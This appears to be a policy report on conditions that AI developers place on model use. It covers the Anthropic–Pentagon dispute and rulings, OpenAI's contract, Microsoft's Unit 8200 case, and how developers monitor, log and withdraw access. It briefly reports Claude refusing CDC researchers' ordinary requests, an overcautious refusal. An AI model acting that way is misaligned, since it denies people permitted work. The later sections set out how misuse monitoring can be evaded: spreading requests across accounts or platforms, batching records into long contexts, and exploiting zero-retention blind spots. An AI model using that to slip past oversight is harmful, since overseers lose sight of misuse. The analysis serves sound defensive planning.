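The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was satisfied with Anthropic at first. It awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the court found no sign that anyone in the department then considered Anthropic's usage restrictions a security risk.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which barred the use of Claude in lethal autonomous warfare and in mass surveillance of Americans.

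Anthropic restricted Claude's use in autonomous warfare because it believed Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows practices that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Amodei and Michael exchanged drafts for three months. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. Anthropic apparently meant this as flexibility, but Michael described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Commanders have good reason to dislike a condition that depends on someone answering a call, and exceptions agreed in advance would have been safer for both sides.

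On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable but that other vendors had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, Hegseth would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as dangerous and the other treats it as indispensable.

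Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

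#### Two laws and two rulings

The department had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the results differ. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had acted illegally. Under the law in that case, a supply chain risk is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit that definition. She also held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. The ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier.

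The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (25 September 2026), a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the department's decision by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to do certain tasks, and that good motives make no difference.

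Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) recounts that the majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would violate its terms. Both incidents look weaker as evidence in the California record. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Amodei had confirmed there was no objection to what appears to be the same operation. But the appeals court had to decide only whether the department's fear was reasonable, and an army has reason to worry about a tool that might refuse during a battle.

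Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". Henderson thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

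For now, the department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) adds that the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported on 18 November that the government opposed the request. On 20 November, with the request still undecided, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

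If the ruling stands, developers face an awkward choice. A condition that exists only in writing is weak, but the majority treated Anthropic's willingness to enforce its conditions through training as part of the risk. A developer that supplies the US military should at least disclose every refusal it has built into the model and let the customer test for those refusals before relying on it.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

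OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The first two match Anthropic's, but the contract allows "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused.

The published clauses show how both can be true. The weapons clause forbids the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department writes its own policy, so if neither that policy nor any law or regulation requires human control, the clause forbids nothing. The surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing legal authorities.

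Fortune (2026) reported the objection that what counts as lawful can change. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. In the published text, though, only the directive on autonomous weapons has a date. The surveillance clause cites several laws and "applicable DoD directives" without dates, so a court could read it as referring to whichever versions are in force at the time. The full contract may settle this, but OpenAI has published only extracts.

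After several days of criticism, OpenAI and the department added new language on 2 March. It bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and it covers personal data bought from commercial sources. TechRadar quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledging that the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered". OpenAI also said it had been assured that military intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement, but the clauses it published don't include that assurance.

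OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the model. It runs the model in the cloud, with its own safeguards and security-cleared staff involved, and argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. This arrangement probably gives OpenAI more real control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, although a weapon with a network connection could in principle take orders from the cloud. The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the case against Anthropic, because a supplier that updates its safeguards during operations has at least as much power to make a model refuse as one that can't change its model after delivery.

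### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft faced a similar question in 2025 about a foreign customer it was already supplying. On 6 August the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped to choose targets for air strikes in Gaza.

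Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military that spring. In May it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the August report, it opened a second review with an outside law firm. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that this review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled those services for the unit concerned.

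Smith cited two principles: Microsoft doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and it respects its customers' privacy. To protect that privacy, the reviewers had read only Microsoft's own business records, not the stored calls. Microsoft based its decision on its terms of service, and Smith did not accuse the unit of breaking Israeli law.

The condition partly worked, in that Microsoft withdrew particular services and kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including those for cybersecurity. But it acted only after journalists had told it what to look for. The *Guardian* also reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, so the surveillance may have continued without Microsoft.

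### Who should decide

The argument for letting the government set the conditions is that voters choose it and courts review it, while nobody elected Anthropic. If every supplier added its own list of forbidden uses, a commander would have to remember which model permitted which operation. Even a Lawfare article that found serious legal faults in the designation accepted that Claude raised some concerning questions about vendor reliability. One company's refusal is a nuisance, but if the few companies able to build such models all refused the same use, they would in effect have made a law.

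On the other side, a supplier that declines to sell something to a government doesn't overrule it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department to another vendor, and Hegseth said there were many to choose from. The developer may also know things the customer doesn't. Whether Claude can be trusted to select targets is partly a technical question, and Anthropic had tested the model.

Anthropic's case on surveillance is less technical. It claimed that the law had fallen behind, which is plausible, though a company has no special authority to decide that. Laws written when a person had to read each file provide little protection against a system that can read all of them, and a government in a hurry to use the system has little reason to update the laws first. The department partly accepted this point when it agreed to OpenAI's clause on commercially bought data, since the clause would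 be unnecessary if the law already settled the matter.

In most cases, whether a supplier's limit on use is reasonable depends on when the supplier sets it. Before signing, a supplier should be free to refuse a use, openly and for stated reasons, and the customer should be free to go elsewhere. Once a government depends on the model, the supplier shouldn't add new limits during an operation, though it may enforce those both sides agreed to, as Microsoft did. By this standard, Anthropic was entitled to insist on its two conditions, and the department was entitled to end the contract. The attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor went well beyond ending the contract. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld is a closer call. It mostly keeps Claude out of the department's own work, but it still labels a company a security risk for refusing a contract term. In asking for a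 rehearing, Anthropic argued that this exposes other American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

### A vague clause and a checkable one

Better drafting wouldn't have resolved that disagreement, but it would have made clear what the two sides disagreed about. OpenAI's original clause said that the system "shall not be used for unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information". Almost any rule is a constraint, so a programme that collected everybody's location data under an internal memo might comply. The March version depends on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", so an inspector would have to prove a motive. A checkable clause could read like this:

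> The operator may not use the service to search, link or summarise records about a person in the United States, including records it has bought, unless a court order or written authorisation names that person. This does not apply to the operator's own staff. The operator will do this work only in the project listed in Schedule A, record the authorisation number with each request, and keep these entries for two years. Every quarter, the inspector named in Schedule B will compare 200 randomly chosen requests with their authorisations. The operator will report any request that lacks one within three working days and suspend the project until the inspector has reviewed it. A second breach within a year will end the operator's access.

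An inspector can apply this clause by checking whether the request has a valid authorisation, without knowing what anyone intended. The clause covers five of the six parts of a condition. The sixth, passing the service on, would need its own sentence.

The authorisation rule would restrict harmless work, such as summarising letters from the public, until the parties added more exceptions. An official could also sign authorisations in bulk, so the contract should limit who may sign them and how many people each may name. Random checks would find common breaches much more reliably than rare ones. If 2% of requests lacked an authorisation, 200 checks would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one, but if only one request in a thousand did, the chance would be about 18%. On a classified network, the inspector would need security clearance, and the form of supply would determine whether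 the developer could learn the results.

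## Testing whether the conditions can be kept, and choosing the form of supply

The hospital's security firm has agreed to attack only systems that it has permission to test. If it reaches OpenAI's model through Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI doesn't receive its requests. Amazon may keep some of them, but an employee who read one would see an attack on an appointment system and couldn't tell whether the hospital had agreed to it. OpenAI should find this out before it signs the contract, while it can still change the condition or the form of supply.

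### The feasibility assessment

A feasibility assessment is a test, before supply begins, of whether the developer could observe, enforce and withdraw each condition in practice. The developer takes the conditions one at a time and asks five questions:

1. Could anyone see a breach, and which record would show it?
2. Who would see it, and would they tell the developer?
3. How soon would they see it, compared with how quickly the harm would follow?
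4. Could the developer stop it, and how much legitimate work would stop too?
5. What would the operator still have after the developer withdrew access?

The third question is easy to neglect. A Mythos model once wrote an exploit in 31 minutes, so a review of last month's logs would come too late to prevent a break-in. The same review may come early enough to stop a surveillance programme that takes a year to build.

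The security firm's condition fails at the first question, because no single record shows both the target and the permission. The developer could require the firm to run its tests through a gateway that reaches only the addresses listed in the client's letter. The gateway would block attacks on any other address, so the developer could enforce that part of the condition. It couldn't enforce the rest, because a tester could still copy an exploit out of the system and use it elsewhere without the gateway detecting it.

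If another company holds the evidence of a breach, the contract must require that company to report what it sees. If nobody outside the operator could detect a breach, the developer can rewrite the condition, supply less, or accept that it has only the operator's promise.

### Testing the operator's capacity

Some of the answers depend on the operator. If a developer asks who used the model at 3 a.m. last Tuesday and the firm keeps no logs, nobody can say. A short rehearsal is better evidence of capacity than a signed attestation:

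- **Security:** remove one user and time how long that person's access keeps working.
- **Trained staff:** give two testers a finding that is a false alarm and see whether they notice.
- **Logging:** pick a request from three weeks ago and ask the firm to trace it to a person, a client and a letter of permission.
- **Incident response:** call the emergency number on a Sunday and report an invented leak.

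The logs can be simple. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, a guide to using Claude on Microsoft's AI platform, recommends keeping at least 30 days of activity, and Google Cloud advises the same so that operators can trace misuse by their own users. Incident response can fail because a contact address is out of date. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, emails its questions about suspected abuse to the address on the account and may suspend a customer that doesn't reply, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, so a firm could lose access to its model if that address belonged to a former employee.

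Developers can borrow some controls from other kinds of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) collects safeguards for giving outside researchers access to test models, many of them taken from auditing. They include accounts that expire automatically and limits that give each person only the access their role requires. An account that expires with the hospital's contract is safer than one the developer promises to shut down, because nobody has to remember to close it.

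### The Daybreak partner programme

A developer can fit the form of supply to the conditions, as OpenAI does with its partner programme. OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak users from passing the service on, but it lets partners serve customers, who receive findings but don't use the model themselves.

OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program* describes two forms of supply. In a product integration, the partner builds an approved capability into a bounded function of its own product. A hospital might press a button to have its code checked and get back a ranked list of flaws, but it could not type a different request. In a managed service, the partner's trained staff run the model and give the hospital the results. OpenAI's engineers help partners build and test both kinds, including the safeguards.

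Under this arrangement, the hospital can't use the model to attack another hospital, because it has no access to the model. OpenAI only has to supervise a few partners, not all their clients. The partner's experts can also discard false alarms before the hospital spends money on them. If OpenAI ends the partnership, the hospital keeps only a report on its own systems.

The partner takes on the work that OpenAI avoids. It first has to verify that each client owns the systems it wants tested, because a criminal could subscribe to a scanning product and enter a hospital's web address as their own. The partner can ask the client to place a code on the site to prove control of it, although a criminal with an administrator's stolen password could do that too. The partner also has to define each job, supervise its testers and protect the findings. If it has 500 clients with 20 unrepaired flaws each,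 one break-in would expose 10,000 flaws in its clients' systems.

According to OpenAI, the safeguards vary with the job and may involve identity checks, agreed limits on what a test covers, activity records and supervision by staff. That sets no public minimum, and a partner paid by its clients has some reason to ask them few questions. *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay by the founder of the Drupal web software project, argues that responsibility for harm should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choices. On that principle, the partner should be responsible for failing to check a client, and OpenAI should be responsible for admitting the partner and relaxing the model's refusals. OpenAI would need to inspect the partner's work, perhaps by reading a random sample of permission letters every quarter.

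### What a developer can see through a cloud platform

When a developer sells its model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud company may hold the only copy of the requests.

Amazon copies each model into accounts it owns. AWS states that model developers cannot access those accounts, so they cannot see the logs or customers' prompts. Anthropic obtained an exception. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. Amazon has since ended that arrangement. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon now keeps requests to Fable 5 and its successors in its own systems for up to 30 days, may review them, and sends none of them to Anthropic. For most OpenAI models, Amazon keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags.

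Google Cloud logs everything sent to the Fable and Mythos models on its platform and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. Its employees may read flagged prompts, and it can suspend the customer. Google and Anthropic give different accounts of whether Anthropic also gets the data. Google says customers must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, while Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the data stays in Google's cloud. The platform also has a second version of Claude, which Anthropic manages itself, so customers have to check which one they bought.

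Who operates a model on Microsoft's platform depends on the developer. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its own servers, without a live connection to OpenAI, and doesn't share logs with developers. Anthropic operates Claude on the same platform as its own service, even when Claude runs on Microsoft's machines, and can review flagged content. Fable and Mythos run only on Anthropic's infrastructure.

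If the security firm misuses an OpenAI model on Bedrock, OpenAI can withdraw the firm's Daybreak approval, but only after someone else tells it about the breach. If an operator splits its work between Amazon and Google, each company sees only part of it and the developer may see none, so a pattern of misuse can escape everyone's notice. A developer that depends on a cloud partner therefore needs a contract that requires the partner to report breaches. It should also date its assessment, since the arrangement for Fable 5 on Bedrock changed within months.

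### Supplying a model without keeping records

Hospitals and banks often ask for zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no record of requests and answers. The developer can still screen each request as it arrives but can't compare it with earlier ones. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work.

For this reason Anthropic has required 30 days' data retention since it launched Fable 5, and it lost some business as a result. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reported that Microsoft had limited its own employees' use of the model while lawyers examined the policy. In July, InfoQ (2026) quoted a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, refused to use Claude through Microsoft because of how Anthropic handled the data.

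Both developers have since designed compromises. OpenAI calls its version Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, where automated systems search it for patterns across requests. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer sees the full alert and can share the content to appeal. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that early customers were testing the system.

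Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar design, which can also keep the data in the customer's cloud account. The alerts go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them.

These designs should help a bank catch a thief using a stolen key, but they are weaker if the operator itself is breaking the rules. Under Anthropic's design, the person who receives the alert may work for the person who caused it. Under OpenAI's, OpenAI would at least learn that something was wrong, but it might have to suspend a customer without reading the evidence.

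Both companies can still withdraw zero retention. OpenAI can do so for a particular customer's use of a model if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then review flagged content. It must first notify the customer in writing, which would also warn a customer who is misusing the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* reserves a right to withdraw zero retention in response to misuse and notes that real-time screening continues. Anthropic also lets eligible customers use its Fable models with plain zero retention until the new system is ready, or until 31 December 2026 on Bedrock. In the meantime, it is doing without the stored data that it said effective detection requires.

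### Isolated installations

When a model runs in an air-gapped installation, the developer sees only what the operator chooses to pass on. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes the product's air-gapped version as operating entirely within the customer's perimeter. Google Cloud says its equipment for running Gemini on site ranges from a single server to hundreds of racks.

SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* names three Singaporean government bodies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early adopters of Google's on-site service. The site may also belong to a company other than the customer. StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* (2026) announced that customers could run Gemini in the data centres of Cirrascale, a cloud company. A developer that approves an isolated installation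 should therefore ask whose staff have physical access to the machines.

Three laboratories share OpenAI's installation at Los Alamos. A log that records only which laboratory made a request wouldn't identify the person responsible for it.

A developer can stay involved when its models run on a classified network. OpenAI says it retains full discretion over the safety systems it runs for the Department of Defense (CDO Magazine, 2026), and that running them lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

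OpenAI's claim is reasonable for anything a classifier can recognise in a request, but less convincing when a limit depends on facts outside the request, such as how the department obtained somebody's data.

### Comparing the forms of supply

The table applies the five questions to the forms of supply. It assumes that the operator meets the capacity test.

| Form of supply | Who could see a breach | How soon | Could the developer stop it? | What the operator keeps |
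|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | Whoever does the work | Before delivery, if the request reveals the purpose | Yes, by refusing the job | Results already delivered |
| Developer's own service | The developer | Seconds to weeks | Yes | Past answers and anything built from them |
| Cloud platform | Usually the cloud company, sometimes the developer | Seconds to weeks, plus the time to report it | Usually with the cloud company's help | The same |
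| Zero data retention | The operator; the developer may get a limited signal | At once for one request; later or never for a pattern | Yes, perhaps without reading the evidence | The same |
| Isolated installation | The operator and any inspector it admits | At the next inspection | Not remotely | A working model, until someone removes it |
| Weights | Whoever holds them | Perhaps never | No | Everything |

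Brammer (2023) had already concluded, in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, that the risk of "compliance failure" rises as access widens, based on surveys, interviews and an expert working group. But the data arrangement can matter as much as the form of supply. An operator can have the same hosted model in three of these rows, while the developer sees anything from every request to almost none.

Conditions on weights are the hardest to keep. In February 2023 Meta began approving researchers case by case to use its LLaMA model for non-commercial work only. A week later the weights were circulating online.

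### One condition in every row

Suppose a police force accepts the condition "no mass surveillance of a population". It is allowed to use a model to summarise suspects' files, and it opens about 200 cases a month. It then starts to profile every resident of a city of 500,000, with one request per resident. Each request looks like permitted work, so only the number of requests reveals the surveillance.

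If the developer supplied only results, it would have to accept the records of 500,000 people and write the profiles itself. It would know what the job was and could refuse it. If it delivered the profiles by mistake, it couldn't take them back.

If the force used the developer's own service, anyone who counted the stored requests would discover the project. Even if the force spread the work over five years, 30 days of logs would contain about 8,200 profiles instead of the expected 200. But the developer has to know the expected number, so the force should declare its caseload before supply begins. Closing the account would stop new profiles, but the force would keep the ones it already had.

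**On a cloud platform**, the cloud company might have to count the profiles, and it would need the same declared figure. If the force split the work evenly between two platforms, each would hold about 4,100 profiles a month, which is still far too many. If it spread the work over 20 accounts under different names, each account would hold about 410, which could pass for a busy month.

**Zero data retention.** Screening one request at a time would find nothing unusual. The newer systems could count across requests if their designers had set them to detect surveillance, but Anthropic's published examples are offensive cyber and biological work and stolen credentials. Anthropic's design would also send the alert to the police force.

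In an isolated installation, the evidence is in the force's own logs. An inspector could compare these with the force's authorisations, but would have to read them on the machine rather than rely on a copy the force has prepared. The developer could withhold updates, but the force could keep using the version it has.

**Weights.** The force could switch off logging altogether and continue for as long as it had processors to run the model.

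On the hosted forms, a limit on volume would help more than a better definition of surveillance. The developer should limit the amount of text as well as the number of requests, because the force could put many residents' records into one request. At 300 requests a month, the force would need about 139 years to profile the city one resident at a time. But most Claude models on Microsoft's platform accept a million tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads) at once. If each resident's record took 2,000 tokens, the force could send 500 records together and ask which people had attended a protest. It would cover the whole city in 1,000 requests, which would take less than four months.

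### Conditions that nobody can check

Some conditions will fail the assessment however the developer words them. One rule for these cases is to treat a condition nobody can check as only a promise. When comparing benefit with harm, the developer first estimates the harm as if the condition didn't exist, then lowers the estimate only as far as the operator's past conduct justifies.

One objection is that contracts deter people even when nobody is watching, because a court can award damages years later, an auditor may ask to see the files, and a firm that breaks its word can lose its other customers. Unit 8200 lost Microsoft's services only after journalists exposed it, which gives this objection some support. A developer that can't detect a breach itself may still learn of it from a former employee or a newspaper.

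These deterrents have limits. A right to audit makes the condition checkable, so the rule no longer applies, but on an isolated network that right is of little use until someone has clearance to exercise it. A court needs evidence of a breach, which the developer lacks. If the penalty for a breach is $5 million and the chance of discovery is 2%, the expected cost is $100,000, and an operator that stands to gain $1 million may take the risk. Reputation restrains a security firm that depends on accreditation and referrals much more than it restrains an intelligence agency with no competitors.

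The operator's clean record is also weak evidence if nobody could have detected earlier breaches, because a dishonest operator would have a clean record too. The security firm's ten years of work for hospitals are much stronger evidence than a police force's ten years of secret searches, because a hospital that suffered damage would probably have complained.

The rule is still the right starting point, though the developer should also keep the condition in the contract. The condition is easy to write down, and it gives the developer grounds to act if it learns of a breach. But the developer shouldn't rely on it to justify a riskier form of supply. It should choose such a form only if it could accept what would happen if the operator broke the promise.

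This is hard on operators with a good reason for isolation. A nuclear weapons laboratory can't send its secrets to an ordinary cloud service, and it may have done nothing to earn suspicion. The developer can offer it a less capable model, so that a broken promise would do less harm, or ask it to admit an inspector with the required security clearance. If the laboratory needs the most capable model and won't accept an inspector, the developer should either decline or record that it is relying on trust.

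## Keeping control after supply has begun

A developer that supplies hosted access can still restrict or withdraw it after supply has begun. In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed ways to do this, assuming that tests before release will sometimes miss a danger. They adapted incident response, the routine security teams use to prepare for, detect, contain and recover from break-ins. Their measures include restricting particular users, limiting how often anyone can call the model, and shutting it down. They also advised developers to get customers to accept these measures before an emergency. The approach requires continuing control over access, so it doesn't work for copies of the weights.

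OpenAI's action plan of April 2026 lists similar measures. If the risk rises, OpenAI may block more requests, add friction to an account, reduce quotas, make users sign in again, move them to a lower tier or remove their access. But the company has to notice a problem before it can respond, and for that it needs to know who sent which request.

### Switches, addresses and logs

After OpenAI approves an organisation's own security team for Daybreak, the usual safeguards stay in place until an owner of the organisation's API account enables the reduced ones for a named project, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Someone who manages only that project can't enable them, and the account's default project isn't eligible.

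Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, software must also specify a Daybreak tier each time it calls one of OpenAI's newer models. If a programmer leaves the setting out, the call gets ordinary safeguards, whereas earlier models defaulted to the highest tier available. The new default is safer, since the worst result of forgetting it is an unnecessary refusal.

Daybreak Red customers must enforce single sign-on, which ties access to the organisation's own staff directory. When the organisation removes a departing tester from the directory, the tester should also lose access to the model. GPT-6 Cyber requires approved network addresses by default, so a stolen key is of little use to a thief who can't also get into the organisation's network. A project with zero data retention generally also needs OpenAI's Private Safety Processing.

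These controls also make misuse easier to spot. If the team does all its exploit work in one project, a burst of exploit requests from any other project is suspicious. The onboarding guide also excludes "externally offered security services" from internal use, a point the general Daybreak rules leave open. The hospital's security firm tests other people's systems for a living, so it belongs in the partner programme.

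By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. A log can contain the request, the answer and the results from the classifiers that screened them. If the hospital discovers a break-in after 45 days, the developer may have already deleted its logs, so the contract should require the firm to keep its own for longer, perhaps a year. OpenAI also compares suspicious activity with threat intelligence after the event, to find hijacked accounts and accounts that belong to known attackers.

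### A thousand alarms for ten misuses

Most requests are harmless, so misuse is hard to find even with a good detector. Suppose customers send a million requests, of which 10 are misuse. The detector catches 95% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. On average, it raises 9.5 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are correct.

If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alarm, reviewing the roughly 1,000 alarms from a million requests takes about 168 hours, or four weeks for one person. If a million requests arrive every day, the developer needs 21 full-time reviewers.

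Catching more misuse barely helps, because a detector that caught all 10 misuses would still raise 1,000 false alarms. Reducing false alarms helps much more, and so does counting alarms by account. Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 accounts that send 100 each, and one account is responsible for all 10 misuses. If reviewers investigate an account only after it has triggered three alarms, they will almost certainly investigate the one responsible. Only one or two other accounts will reach three alarms by chance.

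| Detector or rule | What reviewers must read | How much of it is real |
|---|---|---|
| As above | About 1,010 requests | 1 in 106 |
| Catches all misuse | About 1,010 requests | 1 in 101 |
| Wrongly flags only 0.01% | About 110 requests | 1 in 12 |
| Review at three alarms per account | 2 or 3 accounts | 2 in 5 |

The last row is too optimistic because, in practice, false alarms cluster in a few accounts. A penetration tester's legitimate work looks like an attack, so that account might raise 50 alarms a week while a thief with a stolen key raises two. Declaring a narrow purpose for each project helps. If the firm has declared that a project is for reviewing the hospital's code, the developer can set the detector to ignore ordinary code review on that project and flag an exploit aimed at an outside address.

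An attacker can also divide the ten requests among ten accounts, so that no account reaches three alarms. This is one reason Anthropic wants to compare stored traffic across accounts. Vetting makes dividing requests harder, since each new account needs another identity that passes the checks.

Vetting makes each alarm less informative, however, because the customers are more honest. If it removed nine of the 10 misuses, the detector would still raise about 1,000 false alarms, and only about 1 alarm in 1,050 would be real. Vetting is still worthwhile, since there is less misuse to miss and a few hundred vetted firms send far fewer requests than the public. It also makes alarms quicker to settle, because the reviewer can call a named person and ask for the client's letter of permission.

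### Review, limits and repeated checks

Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older page, describes a system in which rules and thresholds trigger some actions automatically, while staff decide the unusual cases and audit the classifiers. The audit is difficult because reviewers who read only flagged requests learn how many alarms are false, but not how much misuse the detector misses. In the example, one request in every two million is misuse that the detector misses, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests would have about a 0.5% chance of containing any. A developer will learn more if its own staff send realistic misuse from test accounts and count how much gets through.

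A limit on volume works even when the detector fails. If the security firm normally sends 300 requests a day and its limit is 500, a thief gets at most 500 on the first day, and the firm will probably notice when its own requests start to fail. The developer can raise the limit when the firm takes on a larger client.

Approval also goes out of date. A firm that passed every check in January may have new owners by June. OpenAI gave existing individual Daybreak users until 1 October 2026 to adopt stricter account security or lose access. It can also withdraw approval from someone who later turns that security off, and that person then has to verify their identity again and reapply, even if they turn it back on. Suppliers should recheck an organisation when its owner, administrator or country changes, and every year in case a change goes unreported.

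The operator often knows about a problem before the developer does, for example when a tester loses a laptop. OpenAI's action plan lists abuse reporting among the duties of customers who get its more permissive models. A reporting duty needs a short deadline, perhaps a day, and a promise not to punish an operator for an honest and prompt report. An operator that expects to lose its access over a lost laptop has a reason not to report it.

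An audit can catch problems that the operator has missed. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI study of outside evaluators, lists "access persistence" among seven kinds of security risk. The same risk arises with operators when a job finishes but the key still works. An auditor can compare the users the developer approved with the operator's current staff and with the keys that worked last week, and ask about any mismatches.

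### The outsiders who used Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of outsiders in a private online forum had been regularly using Claude Mythos Preview, one of the world's most restricted models, since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. They had reached it through a contractor's environment.

The story came from a person familiar with the matter. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access still worked while reporters were checking the claim. If Anthropic's monitoring had flagged the access by then, nobody had cut it off.

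Anthropic, which was still investigating, said it had no evidence that the activity had affected its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's environment. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed exactly how the group got in, whether it had revoked the group's access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. No fuller public account seems to have followed, so it is still unknown when the access ended.

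The group's harmless behaviour may help explain why the group lasted so long. A detector that looks for attacks won't flag an ordinary question, even from someone who shouldn't have access. A list of approved network addresses might not have helped either, if the requests came from the contractor's addresses on that list. Counting users might have worked better, because a contractor should know how many of its staff use the model, and a developer that requires individual sign-ins can compare that number with its own count.

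David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, calls the Mythos leak "bound to happen" because thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). Simple arithmetic supports him. If 3,000 people each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 95%. With 1,000 people, it would still be 63%. Limiting the number of users helps, but a developer that supplies dozens of organisations should expect a leak at some point and plan to find it within hours.

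### From friction to revocation

OpenAI wants its safeguards to adapt quickly, proportionately and on evidence. For the security firm, the measures on its list might work like this:

| Measure | A case that would justify it | Cost to an honest firm |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter blocking | A new way round the safeguards is spreading | Some legitimate requests fail |
| Friction on the account | Unusual requests with no clear target | A delay, or a question to answer |
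| Lower quota | A sudden jump in volume | Large jobs take longer |
| New sign-in | A login from an unfamiliar place | A minute or two |
| Lower tier | Work outside the approved scope, perhaps by mistake | No exploit writing until the review ends |
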